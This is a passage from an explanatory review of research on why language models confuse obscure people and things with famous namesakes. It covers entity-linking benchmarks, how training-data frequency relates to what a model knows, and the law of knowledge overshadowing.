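Later systems improved the candidate list as well as the scoring. *Evaluating Design Decisions for Dual Encoder-based Entity Disambiguation* (Rücker and Akbik, 2025) describes VERBALIZED, a system that uses no table of names. It turns each mention, with its whole document, into a list of numbers, does the same for a short description of each of about 821,000 entries, and picks the entry whose numbers are closest. It scored 66.3 on Shadow, 65.9 on Top and 98.2 on Tail, compared with 41.5, 57.9 and 98.3 for FusionED, the best earlier system overall. VERBALIZED was about as accurate on lesser-known holders of a name as on famous ones, but it was still much less accurate on both than on entries that don't share a name.

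Their comparison also shows that limiting a system to a list of candidates for each name can hurt its performance on overshadowed entities. An older classifier named FEVRY scored 43.4 on Shadow when it could choose any entry, but 31.9 when it had to choose from a list. On Tail, the list raised its score from 63.8 to 87.6. Such lists help when a name has one likely holder, but work poorly when the intended holder is rarely linked to.

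In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose among 16 candidates found by a search step. The model reads the text and a short description of each candidate, then picks one or answers that none fits. The researchers tried three kinds of search. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4-mini, which had the best average score.

| How the system found the 16 candidates | Shadow cases with the right entry on the list | Score on Shadow | Score on Top | Score on Tail |
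|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's own search | 82.5% | 59.7 | 79.6 | 97.2 |
| Keyword matching | 84.0% | 74.8 | 86.8 | 97.8 |
| VERBALIZED | 95.4% | 83.8 | 84.8 | 97.8 |

With the best candidate list, the model did almost as well on overshadowed entities as on their famous counterparts, though it scored about 13 points lower on both than on Tail. The quality of the other candidates also mattered. Keyword matching included the right entry about as often as Wikipedia's search did, but the model scored 15 points higher on Shadow with keyword matching. Polat and colleagues think this is probably because Wikipedia's search often returns broad or uninformative pages, including disambiguation pages.

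The Top and Shadow scores in the last row are nearly equal, but VERBALIZED put the right entry on the list less often for Top cases (89.6%) than for Shadow cases. Dividing each score by that coverage suggests that, when the right entry was on the list, the model chose it about 95% of the time for Top and 88% for Shadow. The prior may explain some of that gap. In a sample of 30 news mentions on which the three search methods led to different answers, the researchers found several in which "England" meant the national football team. The model chose the country, even though the team was on the list and the text described a match.

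This kind of error does not require a shared name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they tended to prefer well-known wrong answers to lesser-known right ones. For example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the answer was Marie de' Medici, who has fewer Wikipedia page views. Choosing from a candidate list amounts to answering a multiple-choice question, so fame may influence the choice even when the names differ.

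When the keyword search left the right entity off the list of candidates, GPT-5.4-mini answered "none", as it was allowed to, in only 45% of cases, averaged over nine datasets. In the rest, it linked the name to the wrong entity. The right entity did have an entry in these cases, but the model would be in a similar position with someone who had no entry, because every candidate on the list would be wrong.

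Letting a model reason before it chooses can help when names are identical, at least in small models. Haffoudhi and colleagues compared models with up to about four billion parameters that either rated each candidate separately or reasoned about the whole list. At the largest size, reasoning raised the Shadow score from 44.1 to as much as 49.6, but the average over nine datasets fell from 81.0 to 80.4. In tests on fan encyclopedias about subjects such as *Star Trek* and Lego, the largest gain, 8.7 points, was on mentions that matched an entry's title except for a phrase added to the title to distinguish it from others with the same name. Other kinds of mention gained at most 4.0 points. Reasoning was worth the extra computation mainly when the name alone could not identify the entity.

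### Ambiguous names without a text or a list

Someone who asks a chatbot about a name usually doesn't supply a passage or a list of candidates. Sedova and colleagues came closer to that situation when they tested six models on 49 names that each belong to both a company and something else. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the test shows how a model can know about both holders of a name and still answer about the wrong one.

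The researchers first checked that every model could describe both meanings of a name when told which one was meant, so that a later failure could not be explained by a lack of knowledge. To find each model's default meaning, they then asked it to group a set of names by what they had in common, without giving a criterion. Like ShadowLink's Neutral sentences, this request contains no clue to the intended meaning. All six models treated names like Puma and Lynx as animals, and names like Boeing and Dell as companies.

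Next the researchers asked for a property, such as a founding year or a date of birth, without saying which meaning they wanted. Naming the type, as in "company Apple", raised the share of correct readings by about 14 points for default meanings, to 99.0%, and by about 11 points for the others, to 85.1%. For animals, fruits, mythical figures, places and abstract words, this hint brought the share of correct non-company readings above 95%. But for the ten names shared by a person and a company, the share of correct person readings was 62% without the hint and 57% with it. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing was not a person. Each of those two percentages rests on only 60 answers, so the drop may be chance, but the hint clearly did not help as it did for the other types.

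Sedova and colleagues attribute the defaults to popularity, which they measured by Wikipedia page views. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this measure, reporting that entity counts in the public training data of the model OLMo correlated strongly with Wikipedia popularity. Many of the 49 names fit the explanation. The page for Versace the person had three times as many views as the company's, and every model gave the person's date of birth. The page for Philips the company had about 18 times as many views as the person's, and only one model took the question to be about the person.

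Other names do not fit this pattern. The town of Hershey had about a third as many views as the chocolate company, yet every model correctly interpreted a question about its area. The jaguar had more views than the carmaker, but no model gave the animal's speed without a hint. The question may be the reason, since cars have speeds too, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their properties were ambiguous. Popularity therefore influences how models interpret a name, but a question that clearly fits only the lesser-known meaning can sometimes outweigh it.

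The models were also poor at reporting the ambiguity. When the researchers asked whether a name could mean anything else, only Llama-3 answered yes for all 49 names. Some of the others answered no even when they had already described a second meaning.

Each of the 49 names is spelled the same for both of its holders. The researchers chose names that every model knew in both senses, relying partly on intuition. The lesser-known holders are mostly entities like Dell's founder, which are far better documented than a village schoolteacher.

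### Rare entities and shared names

ShadowLink's results suggest that obscurity does little harm without a shared name. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) reports results that seem to differ, from tests of linking in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese. Each item gives a passage, an image and a marked mention, and the system must produce the title of the right English Wikipedia article. An entity counted as rare if it fell in the bottom 5% on any of 15 measures, including page views, article length, the number of Wikidata statements and the number of languages with an article about it. The measures picked out largely different entities, with an average overlap of 37% between the rare sets for any two measures.

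Their best system was an eight-billion-parameter model that alternates between reasoning and searching Wikipedia. It was right 87.9% of the time, against 81.1% for the best earlier system. It made errors on 31.1% of rare entities and 8.4% of the others. The researchers sorted its 841 errors by type. Disambiguation errors, in which the system picked a related but wrong entry, made up 9.0% of the errors on rare entities and 16.3% of the errors on the rest. Because the system made errors on rare entities more often, disambiguation errors still affected about 2.8% of rare entities and 1.4% of the others.

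The percentages are shares of errors, however, and rare entities had many more errors. Multiplying each share by its error rate gives the number of disambiguation errors per 100 mentions:

- rare entities: 31.1 × 0.090 ≈ 2.8
- other entities: 8.4 × 0.163 ≈ 1.4

So the system confused rare entities with others about twice as often. The share fell only because other kinds of error rose even faster.

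Pengpun and colleagues chose the rare entities for how little documentation or attention they had, whether or not anything else shared their names. The entities were therefore not necessarily overshadowed, and the set resembles ShadowLink's Tail subset more than its Shadow subset.

Errors on rare entities were common in the multilingual test, even though GENRE and REL got over 90% of Tail right, partly because the tasks differ. Tail supplies an English sentence containing the English name of an entry, while in the multilingual test the system often has to work out the English title from a name in another script before it can search for it. In 72% of all the errors, on rare and common entities together, the right article never appeared in the search results, so the system could not weigh it against a rival. The scoring is also strict. Answers in the category the researchers call "name format"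 made up 23.0% of the errors on rare entities, and overall accuracy rose from 87.9% to 89.5% when the researchers accepted alternative titles that Wikipedia redirects to the right article.

Some confusions between names may be counted as other kinds of error. In one Japanese passage, 米 was a newspaper abbreviation for the United States, but the system took it for a surname, searched for "Mi surname" and answered with the article on that surname. The researchers classed this as "completely wrong" because the system never searched for the United States, although it had mistaken one meaning of a written name for another. In an Indonesian passage, "Kinabalu" meant a parliamentary constituency. The search listed the city of Kota Kinabalu first and the constituency ninth, and the system chose the city. The researchers did class this as a disambiguation error, and it is one of the few examples in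 this literature where the two entities' names are similar but not identical.

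## How often a fact must appear in training text before a model knows it

An entity-linking system can look up descriptions of the candidates in a catalogue, but a chatbot that answers without retrieval has only its weights. If the weights contain nothing about the person, the chatbot cannot answer correctly, even if it weighs the prior against the context well. Several research groups have measured how much training text a model needs before it knows a fact. Most of their tests cover obscure entities whether or not anything else shares their names, and one covers different forms of a single entity's name. None compares two entities with identical or similar names, so the results are only indirect evidence about mistaken identity.

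### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each quiz question and compared the count with how often models answered correctly. Because text can state a fact in many ways, they treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

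They found these documents with DBpedia Spotlight, one of the linking systems in the ShadowLink test. They ran it over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the collections used to train the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They also ran it on the questions and answers of two public quiz collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. If a question mentioned several entities, they kept the one that appeared most often alongside the answer. They discarded questions for which the system found no entity or no relevant document.

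A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. To see how often this happens, the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some useful information. If a fact has 100 relevant documents, then about 33 of them probably state it.

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when around 10 training documents were relevant to the question, and more than 55% when around 10,000 were. If the rise was even, each tenfold increase in documents added about ten percentage points.

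The researchers found evidence that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. People who could read the relevant passage did best on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents. When fewer than five documents mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, neither the number of documents about the subject nor the number about the answer predicted accuracy. A model trained on many documents about Dante can therefore still fail to answer a question about him if few documents contain the fact.

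To test whether the documents cause the knowledge, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on C4, a large collection of web pages, and the other on C4 with some documents removed. To decide what to remove, they grouped TriviaQA questions into tenfold bands by number of relevant documents, chose 100 questions from each band, and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but the two differed little on questions with few, because the first model had already done badly on those.

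The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, so the researchers compared the two only on questions whose documents they had deleted. The result is good evidence that the models' knowledge of frequent facts depends on those documents, but we can learn little from it about rare facts, because neither model knew much about them.

### More text, larger models and retrieval

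Kandpal and colleagues did not think collecting more text was a promising solution. They expected that multiplying the training data by five would usually bring only a small gain, and they found that a fact that was rare in one collection of text was usually rare in the others. When they ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, the rankings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

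On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, so even large increases in size brought small gains. Extrapolating this trend, the researchers estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B.

Retrieval worked better. GPT-Neo models were much more accurate when given the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, especially on rare facts. Giving them three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search also helped at every document count, although the search was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph for a rare fact.

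Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, reached similar conclusions with a simpler method. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by putting names from Wikidata into templates such as "What is [name]'s occupation?" They measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. The strongest GPT-3 model of the time answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular entities. On those 4,000, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, so size made little difference. A model with 2.7 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 on the same 4,000 when given a retrieved paragraph.

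Retrieval also caused errors. On 10% of PopQA questions, GPT-3 answered correctly on its own but incorrectly when given a retrieved paragraph. The paragraph contained the answer in only 14% of those cases, compared with 42% overall. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed searching only when an entity's page views fall below a threshold. Their best such system scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any system that treated all questions alike.

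The rule of searching only when a subject has few page views could fail when an obscure person shares a name with a famous one. PopQA takes each question from a Wikidata entry, so the researchers already knew whose page views to check. A system that started from the name alone would probably check the famous person's page views and skip the search.

### Whose documents the counts include

Kandpal and colleagues' counts depend on identifying which entity a document mentions, a step that goes wrong for namesakes. They acknowledge that their linking system, DBpedia Spotlight, sometimes misidentifies entities. In the ShadowLink test, it did badly on overshadowed entities and gave no answer for most obscure ones with distinctive names. It may have done better on training text, because whole documents offer more clues than ShadowLink's short snippets. Even so, the counts are probably too low for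 many obscure entities, and some documents about overshadowed people were probably counted toward their famous namesakes.

Suppose ten documents give the birthplace of Emelia Earhart, the schoolteacher, as Omaha, and the linking system assigns eight of them to the pilot. The count for the schoolteacher's birthplace is then two instead of ten, and the system counts eight documents as connecting the pilot with Omaha, where she was not born. If the system assigns all ten to the pilot, the schoolteacher's count is zero and the researchers would discard the question. These errors make the method unreliable for overshadowed people, but they are unlikely to have created the overall trend, since most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents.

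Counting exact names instead of linking each mention to an entity also causes errors, because "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team. *LMEnt* annotated all of English Wikipedia with the entity that each mention refers to, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and compared searches of this annotated text with searches for names alone. As more passages were retrieved per entity, the annotated search stayed at least 97% accurate. A search for the entity's main name fell to 84%, and a looser search that ignored capital letters and included aliases fell to 27%.

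With these cleaner counts, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer was still the best predictor of whether a model knew a fact, ahead of page views and the number of passages about either entity alone. But frequency did not fully determine what a model knew. During training, a one-billion-parameter model learned 8% of the facts that appeared between one and ten times in a stretch of training, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. It was more likely to know a frequent fact if the text named both entities outright instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president".

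Some researchers leave out shared names when they test what models know. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) excluded entities whose main name also belonged to another entity, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) leaves out entities whose names are likely to be shared. This is sensible for measuring memory, because a model that knows a fact might still answer wrongly by confusing two people. However, these tests cannot show how much a famous namesake adds to the errors about an obscure person.

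### How frequency shapes a model's sense of fame

Few companies publish their training data, which makes the fully open OLMo models useful for this work. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* counted how often entities' names appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text. The researchers sampled 5,000 entities from Wikidata for each of five types (people, places, organisations, artworks and products), then kept the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent of each, 2,000 in all.

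They also asked two OLMo models how popular these entities were. In one test, each model rated every entity from 0 to 1,000. In the other, it chose the more popular of two entities, and the researchers combined the choices into a ranking. The table gives the larger (32-billion-parameter) model's rank correlations with training frequency, averaged over the five types.

| Entities | Wikipedia page views | Model's ratings | Model's choices between pairs |
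|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.755 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| The 1,000 most frequent | 0.408 | 0.358 | 0.509 |
| The 1,000 least frequent | 0.101 | 0.243 | 0.308 |

The model's choices correlated slightly more strongly with training frequency than page views did. The correlations across all 2,000 entities are high partly because the researchers left out the middle of the range, so a model could do well just by telling famous entities from obscure ones. Among the obscure entities, all the correlations are weak. For obscure people, training frequency had a correlation of only 0.003 with page views and 0.137 with the model's choices. PopQA's page views are therefore reasonable for separating famous people from obscure ones, but they don't rank obscure people well.

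A model needs only a rough measure of fame to favour the much better known of two people who share a name. These results suggest that it learns this from how often each person appears in training text, but they do not directly cover shared names. The researchers removed ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, but they still counted each entity's main name. An obscure person with a famous namesake would therefore have a high count and would be unlikely to appear among the least frequent entities.

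### Rare facts in current models

Kandpal's and Mallen's groups measured only whether a model answered correctly, not whether it had stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues measured the two separately and found that current models store most rare facts but often fail to recall them. Reasoning before answering helps with recall. It narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's recall gap between facts on popular and unpopular Wikipedia pages from about 21 points to 12.5.

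Reasoning let models designed for it recall 40–65% of the stored facts they had otherwise failed to recall. It helped with only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored, so it seems mainly to help a model recall what is already in its weights. These results make the estimate of 10^18 parameters, which no current model is near, look too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. The older tests also counted a stored fact as missing if the model could not produce it at once.

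A model may retain some information about an entity named only once in its training text. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim et al., 2026) tested OLMo 2 models on entities whose names appeared exactly once. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity scored 84% on these rare facts, while the model's own answers scored 54%, though the gap narrowed in larger models. The questions were multiple-choice, so some right answers were probably guesses. *LUMOS* counted exact names, so a name counted once could not also refer to someone else in the training text. The Nebraska schoolteacher would be worse off if she were called Amelia, because nearly every appearance of her name would refer to the pilot.

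Reproducing details exactly seems to take far more repetition. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) checked 100 bibliographic records that a model had generated, using each work's citation count as a rough measure of how often it appeared in training text. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count and levelled off at about 1,100 citations. The number of appearances needed therefore depends on the model and the task.

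Whether a question names the entity also matters. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) gave models one fact about an entity and asked them to pick out another. Some questions gave the entity's name and others called it only "the subject". On questions about lesser-known actors, GPT-5.4 scored about 78% with the name and 57% without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 78% and 62%. On well-known actors, both scored at least 95% without the name.

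So a model given only a description recalls facts about a little-known person less reliably than facts about a star. The name is the best cue, but if a star has the same name, it may lead the model to recall facts about the star instead. The test included no shared names, and even its lesser-known actors had Wikipedia articles of at least 15 sentences.

Nishida and colleagues asked 13 models about the same facts using different names for each entity. They took the names from Wikipedia redirects, the pages that send a reader from "Christian Ronaldo" to "Cristiano Ronaldo". Small differences in punctuation, capitals or accents changed the results least, common errors changed them more, and aliases and abbreviations changed them most. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly called Stan Coveleski a baseball player but called "Stan Covaleski" an actor.

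The researchers then separated how often the training text mentions an entity under any name from how often it uses one particular name. For entities' main names, the total count predicted accuracy even after they adjusted for the name's own frequency, with partial correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2. The name's own frequency added almost nothing. These effects are small, but they suggest that what a model learns under one form of a name helps it answer questions that use another.

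This helps someone who misspells a famous name, but it could harm a real person whose name looks like a misspelling, since a model might answer a question about "Emelia" using text about "Amelia". The researchers could not tell whether this happens, because they removed any redirect that matched another entity's name in Wikidata.

### Where rare knowledge gets lost

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, reviewed the research on rare knowledge and divided it into four kinds. Some of it is in languages or dialects with little online text, and some concerns cultures that such text neglects. Some belongs to specialised fields, such as rare diseases and local law. The rest is a matter of time, either because events happened after training ended or because little modern text discusses them. They also identified four points at which a model can lose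 it:

- **Pretraining.** Each appearance of a fact adjusts the weights, so a rare fact has little effect, and later text can overwrite it.
- **Representation.** Tokenizers split rare names into pieces. A network also has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so rare features overlap with common ones.
- **Post-training.** Training on human feedback can teach a model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure.
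- **Generation.** Many systems exclude unlikely tokens when they choose the next one, and the right answer to a rare question may be among them.

The experiments with deleted documents support the pretraining explanation. But Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models made more errors by failing to recall facts than by lacking them. Recall failures made up over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and a larger share of errors in stronger models.

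None of the four kinds that Badhe and colleagues describe involves shared names. The overlap between rare and common features comes closest to explaining why a model confuses one entity with another, since it could let a common fact interfere with a rare one. But it applies to any two features that the network represents in similar ways, whatever the entities are called.

### Invented medical codes

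A study of hospital records seems to contradict the link between how often a fact appears in training text and whether a model knows it. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on 68 discharge summaries, the reports hospitals write when patients leave. The models had to match medical terms to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of numbered medical concepts. Without a search to supply candidate codes, 11% to 19% of the codes they produced did not exist, but a search almost eliminated invented codes.

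The researchers used their company's software to estimate how often each concept appears in 100,000 discharge summaries. They then compared that frequency with how often the models invented a code for the concept. The models invented codes slightly more often for rarer concepts (correlation −0.0386), but frequency accounted for only about 0.15% of the variation in how often they did so.

Frequency in hospital notes is a poor measure of frequency in training text, because the notes are confidential and models learn mostly from public text. The notes also rarely contain SNOMED CT codes. A doctor writes "MCV", for the average size of a patient's red blood cells, without giving its code. To learn the code, a model must see it next to the term, perhaps in a published code list. In Kandpal and colleagues' terms, the study counted how often the subject of the question appears, but the useful count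 is how often the subject and the answer appear together.

The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Many of the terms that most often led to invented codes were abbreviations for routine blood measurements, which are common in hospital notes. Invented codes were also slightly more common for more specific concepts (a correlation of 0.09). Born and colleagues think this is because training data covers general codes better, but they did not measure the training data. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the link between training frequency and knowledge, but it shows that a term can appear often in training text without the model learning a particular fact about it.

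The correlation also covers only codes that do not exist. When the researchers marked the terms in advance, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the expected code 45% of the time and an invented one 14% of the time, so about 41% of its codes were real ones for another concept. Some of these may have been only slightly too broad or too narrow. But these errors are more like substitution than invented codes are, and the study did not report how their rate varied with how common the concept was.

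### Why the wrong answer is about someone else

Low frequency explains why a model may know nothing about the schoolteacher or fail to recall what it has stored, but not why it describes the pilot instead. A model can fill a gap in its knowledge in several ways, most of which don't involve a similar name.

Some guesses draw on what is common. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a model guessing that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. Pythia-12B's answer about "Stan Covaleski" may have been a guess of this kind, since "actor" is a common occupation. Other guesses draw on clues in the name, such as hints of nationality. Mallen and colleagues found that models could often guess an entity's country from its name alone. The medical models made up numbers that looked like codes. A model can also answer "I don't know."

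Some evidence suggests that models favour frequent entities before they have learned the facts. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models and repeatedly asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country that appeared more often in the text. This tendency nearly disappeared when the researchers made all countries about equally frequent, so uneven frequency was a cause of it. Larger OLMo 2 models showed the same early tendency. In the small models it weakened with training but never vanished, and the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent entity.

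However, models that saw too few examples to learn the comparison stopped relying on frequency and chose based on the order in which the question named the countries. These questions also named both entities, whereas a question about Emelia Earhart names only one, so a model must treat that name as Amelia Earhart's before it answers about the pilot.

A model can confuse two things that share a name even when it knows about both. The models in Sedova and colleagues' test could describe both the person and the company that shared a name, yet they still often answered about the wrong one. Competition between frequent and rare facts can also keep a model from using something it knows. Adding more documents about the schoolteacher to the training text would make a model more likely to be able to describe her when the question made clear who she was, but it might still answer about the pilot when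 the question contained only her name.

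## When common knowledge suppresses rare knowledge that shares its words

A model that has learned about both Earharts might still describe the pilot when asked about the schoolteacher, partly because almost every word of the question also appears in questions about the pilot. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this kind of error knowledge overshadowing. They argued that when common and rare statements share most of their words, a model can learn to answer from the shared words and ignore the few that differ.

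Knowledge overshadowing is broader than the overshadowing of entities, since it can affect any facts stated in similar words, whether or not they involve names. Most of the experiments used random tokens or invented events, so they apply only by analogy to people and things with the same or similar names.

### Common and rare statements

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, give the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un, a politician, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. Most text about famous North Koreans is about him, and the word "singer" has too little effect on the answer.

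Overshadowing can occur when a model learns two groups of true statements that share some of their words. Each statement consists of the shared words, a few distinguishing words and an answer. The popular group has m statements, all with the same answer, and the rare group has n statements with a different answer. One training set used to study this contains questions about where invented events took place. In the 5:1 version, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul. Overshadowing occurs when the model reads about the Istanbul event and answers "Dubai".

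Three rates measure the effect:

- The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the popular answer to a question from the popular group, where it is right.
- The hallucination rate, HR, is how often the model gives the popular answer to a question from the rare group, where it is wrong.
- The relative hallucination rate is R = HR / RR.

If a model outputs "Dubai" for 80% of the Dubai events and 60% of the Istanbul events, R is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Dividing by RR, here 0.80, adjusts for how well the model has learned the popular answer, since a model that has never learned "Dubai" cannot wrongly output it.

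The popularity ratio is P = m/n, which is 5 in the Dubai example. The length ratio compares the whole question with its distinguishing words:

L = (length of shared words + length of distinguishing words) / length of distinguishing words

"A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, and only "singer" distinguishes it from a question about a politician. The researchers measure length in tokens, and each word here is one token, so L = 7.

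### The logarithmic law

A fact can be worded in so many ways that no one can count exactly how often it appears in real text. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models from scratch on statements made of randomly sampled tokens, which let them set P and L precisely. They varied P from 2:1 to 100:1, L from 1:1 to 100:1, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, changing one at a time. They used five models from the Pythia family and five others.

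The relative hallucination rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each variable:

- R = α log(P / P₀)
- R = β log(L / L₀)
- R = γ log(S / S₀)

Here S is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore raises R about as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The researchers also used the law to predict how often models would make this error after further training on natural-language questions, including the ones about events. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the observed rate.

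The law can hold only over a limited range, because the rate cannot keep rising forever. The 2024 paper reports these relative rates for random-token statements:

| Model | P = 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
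| Pythia, 160 million | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |

Llama-2 reached 100% at a ratio of 100:1, so a wider gap could not raise the rate. A famous person can easily appear in thousands of times as much text as an obscure one. At such ratios the law predicts only that suppression will be close to its maximum.

Zhang and colleagues attribute overshadowing to overgeneralisation. After training on many statements in which the same shared words lead to the same answer, a model applies that pattern to new statements containing those words, even where the pattern doesn't hold. In one test, they increased weight decay, a training setting that usually helps models generalise, and the hallucination rate rose.

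They support this with a mathematical bound on the model's error on the popular group. One term in the bound is √(log(1/δ) / 2m), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. With δ = 0.05, this term falls from 0.87 when m is 2 to 0.12 when m is 100, so a larger number of popular statements gives a tighter guarantee that the pattern generalises. A second term shrinks as L grows. The bound explains why R should rise with m and L, but not why the rise should be logarithmic. It also covers only the popular group, so applying it to errors on rare statements is an interpretation.

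### Applying the law to near-namesakes

To illustrate the law with the two Earharts, suppose a tokenizer splits "Emelia" into "Em" and "elia", "Amelia" into "Am" and "elia", and "schoolteacher" into "school" and "teacher", and keeps the other words whole.

| Question | Tokens, with the question mark | Distinguishing tokens | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Emelia Earhart born? | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Can you please tell me where Emelia Earhart was born? | 12 | 1 | 12 |
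| Where was schoolteacher Emelia Earhart born? | 9 | 3 ("school", "teacher", "Em") | 3 |

If the law applies, the polite version of the question would be more likely to get an answer about the pilot, because the politeness adds words without adding clues. Mentioning the schoolteacher's job would help. When two people have the same name, the rest of the question has to contain the tokens that distinguish them. Otherwise the question is ambiguous, and even a perfect model could only guess.

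Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat is already dead when it goes into the box. When they asked briefly, the model correctly gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive. When they kept the word "dead" but described the box's contents in more detail, it answered 50%, which is the correct answer for the usual version. This is a single example, but it matches the prediction.

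The analogy with names has a weakness. In the experiments, the popular group contains many distinguishing strings that all lead to one answer. Five different events all took place in Dubai, so the model can learn to ignore the event. Text about the pilot mostly repeats one first name, which does not teach a model to ignore first names. Misspellings are closer to the experiments. If writers also call the pilot "Amilia" and "Emelia", several spellings lead to the same answer, and a model may learn to ignore the spelling. Yona and colleagues' finding that most misspellings of "Barack Obama" activated the same neuron fits this explanation. The law may therefore apply best to famous names that people often misspell.

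Training text can also teach a model to tell two similar entities apart. Hu and colleagues expect frequency to decide between two candidates mainly when the candidates rarely appear together in training. If they appear together, the model can learn which details identify each one. A web page warning readers not to confuse the schoolteacher with the pilot would therefore be useful training text, but few obscure people have such a page.

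*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a test of matching historical names from the Mongol world, includes seven pairs of nearly identical names whose resemblance is misleading. Given only the names, every language model got all seven wrong, along with all five identical-name cases. The samples are tiny and the test doesn't measure whether one name suppressed another, but the results show that real names can be too similar for a model to judge without other evidence. When the models also had historical sources, they scored between 88% and 100% on 98 comparisons of names across languages.

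### Larger models

Under the law, larger models overshadow rare knowledge more, but they also recall more rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics, checked whether the references existed and had the right details, and scored them from 0 to 1. In three of four model families, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by 0.22 to 0.24. Each tenfold increase in the number of scholarly works on a topic raised it by about 0.08. Together, model size and topic size explained 60% of the variation in scores across 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters.

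Both findings can be true because R compares the model's wrong answers on rare questions with its right answers on popular ones. It leaves out how often the model answers rare questions correctly. The figures below are invented to show how this could work:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Popular question, popular answer (RR) | 40% | 90% |
| Rare question, popular answer (HR) | 12% | 54% |
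| Relative hallucination rate (R) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Rare question, correct answer | 5% | 25% |
| Rare question, any other answer | 83% | 21% |

The larger model answers the rare question correctly five times as often, yet its R is twice as high. It makes fewer miscellaneous errors, and gives both the correct answer and the popular answer more often instead. In the Earhart example, a larger model might give more correct answers about the schoolteacher and more answers about the pilot, with fewer refusals and invented answers.

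This explanation fails when R approaches 100%. If RR is also near 100%, the model gives the popular answer to nearly every rare question, so it can get almost none of them right. In those random-token tests, the model cannot have recalled much of the rare group.

The evidence that model size makes overshadowing worse is also uneven. In the 2024 results, the average rate across the four ratios was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model, 78.4% to 78.7% for the three in between, and 82.1% for the largest. At 100:1, the one-billion-parameter model had a higher rate than the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Llama-2 and Mistral averaged about 90%, but they differ from the Pythia models in more than size.

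Smith and colleagues offer an account of memory in which overlap between stored facts should cause fewer problems in larger models. If the facts point in nearly random directions, the typical overlap between two of them shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available, so halving the overlap takes four times as many dimensions. Smith and colleagues cite one estimate that implies a model's width grows as its parameter count to the power 0.4. If width is a fair measure of N, four times the dimensions would require about 32 times as many parameters.

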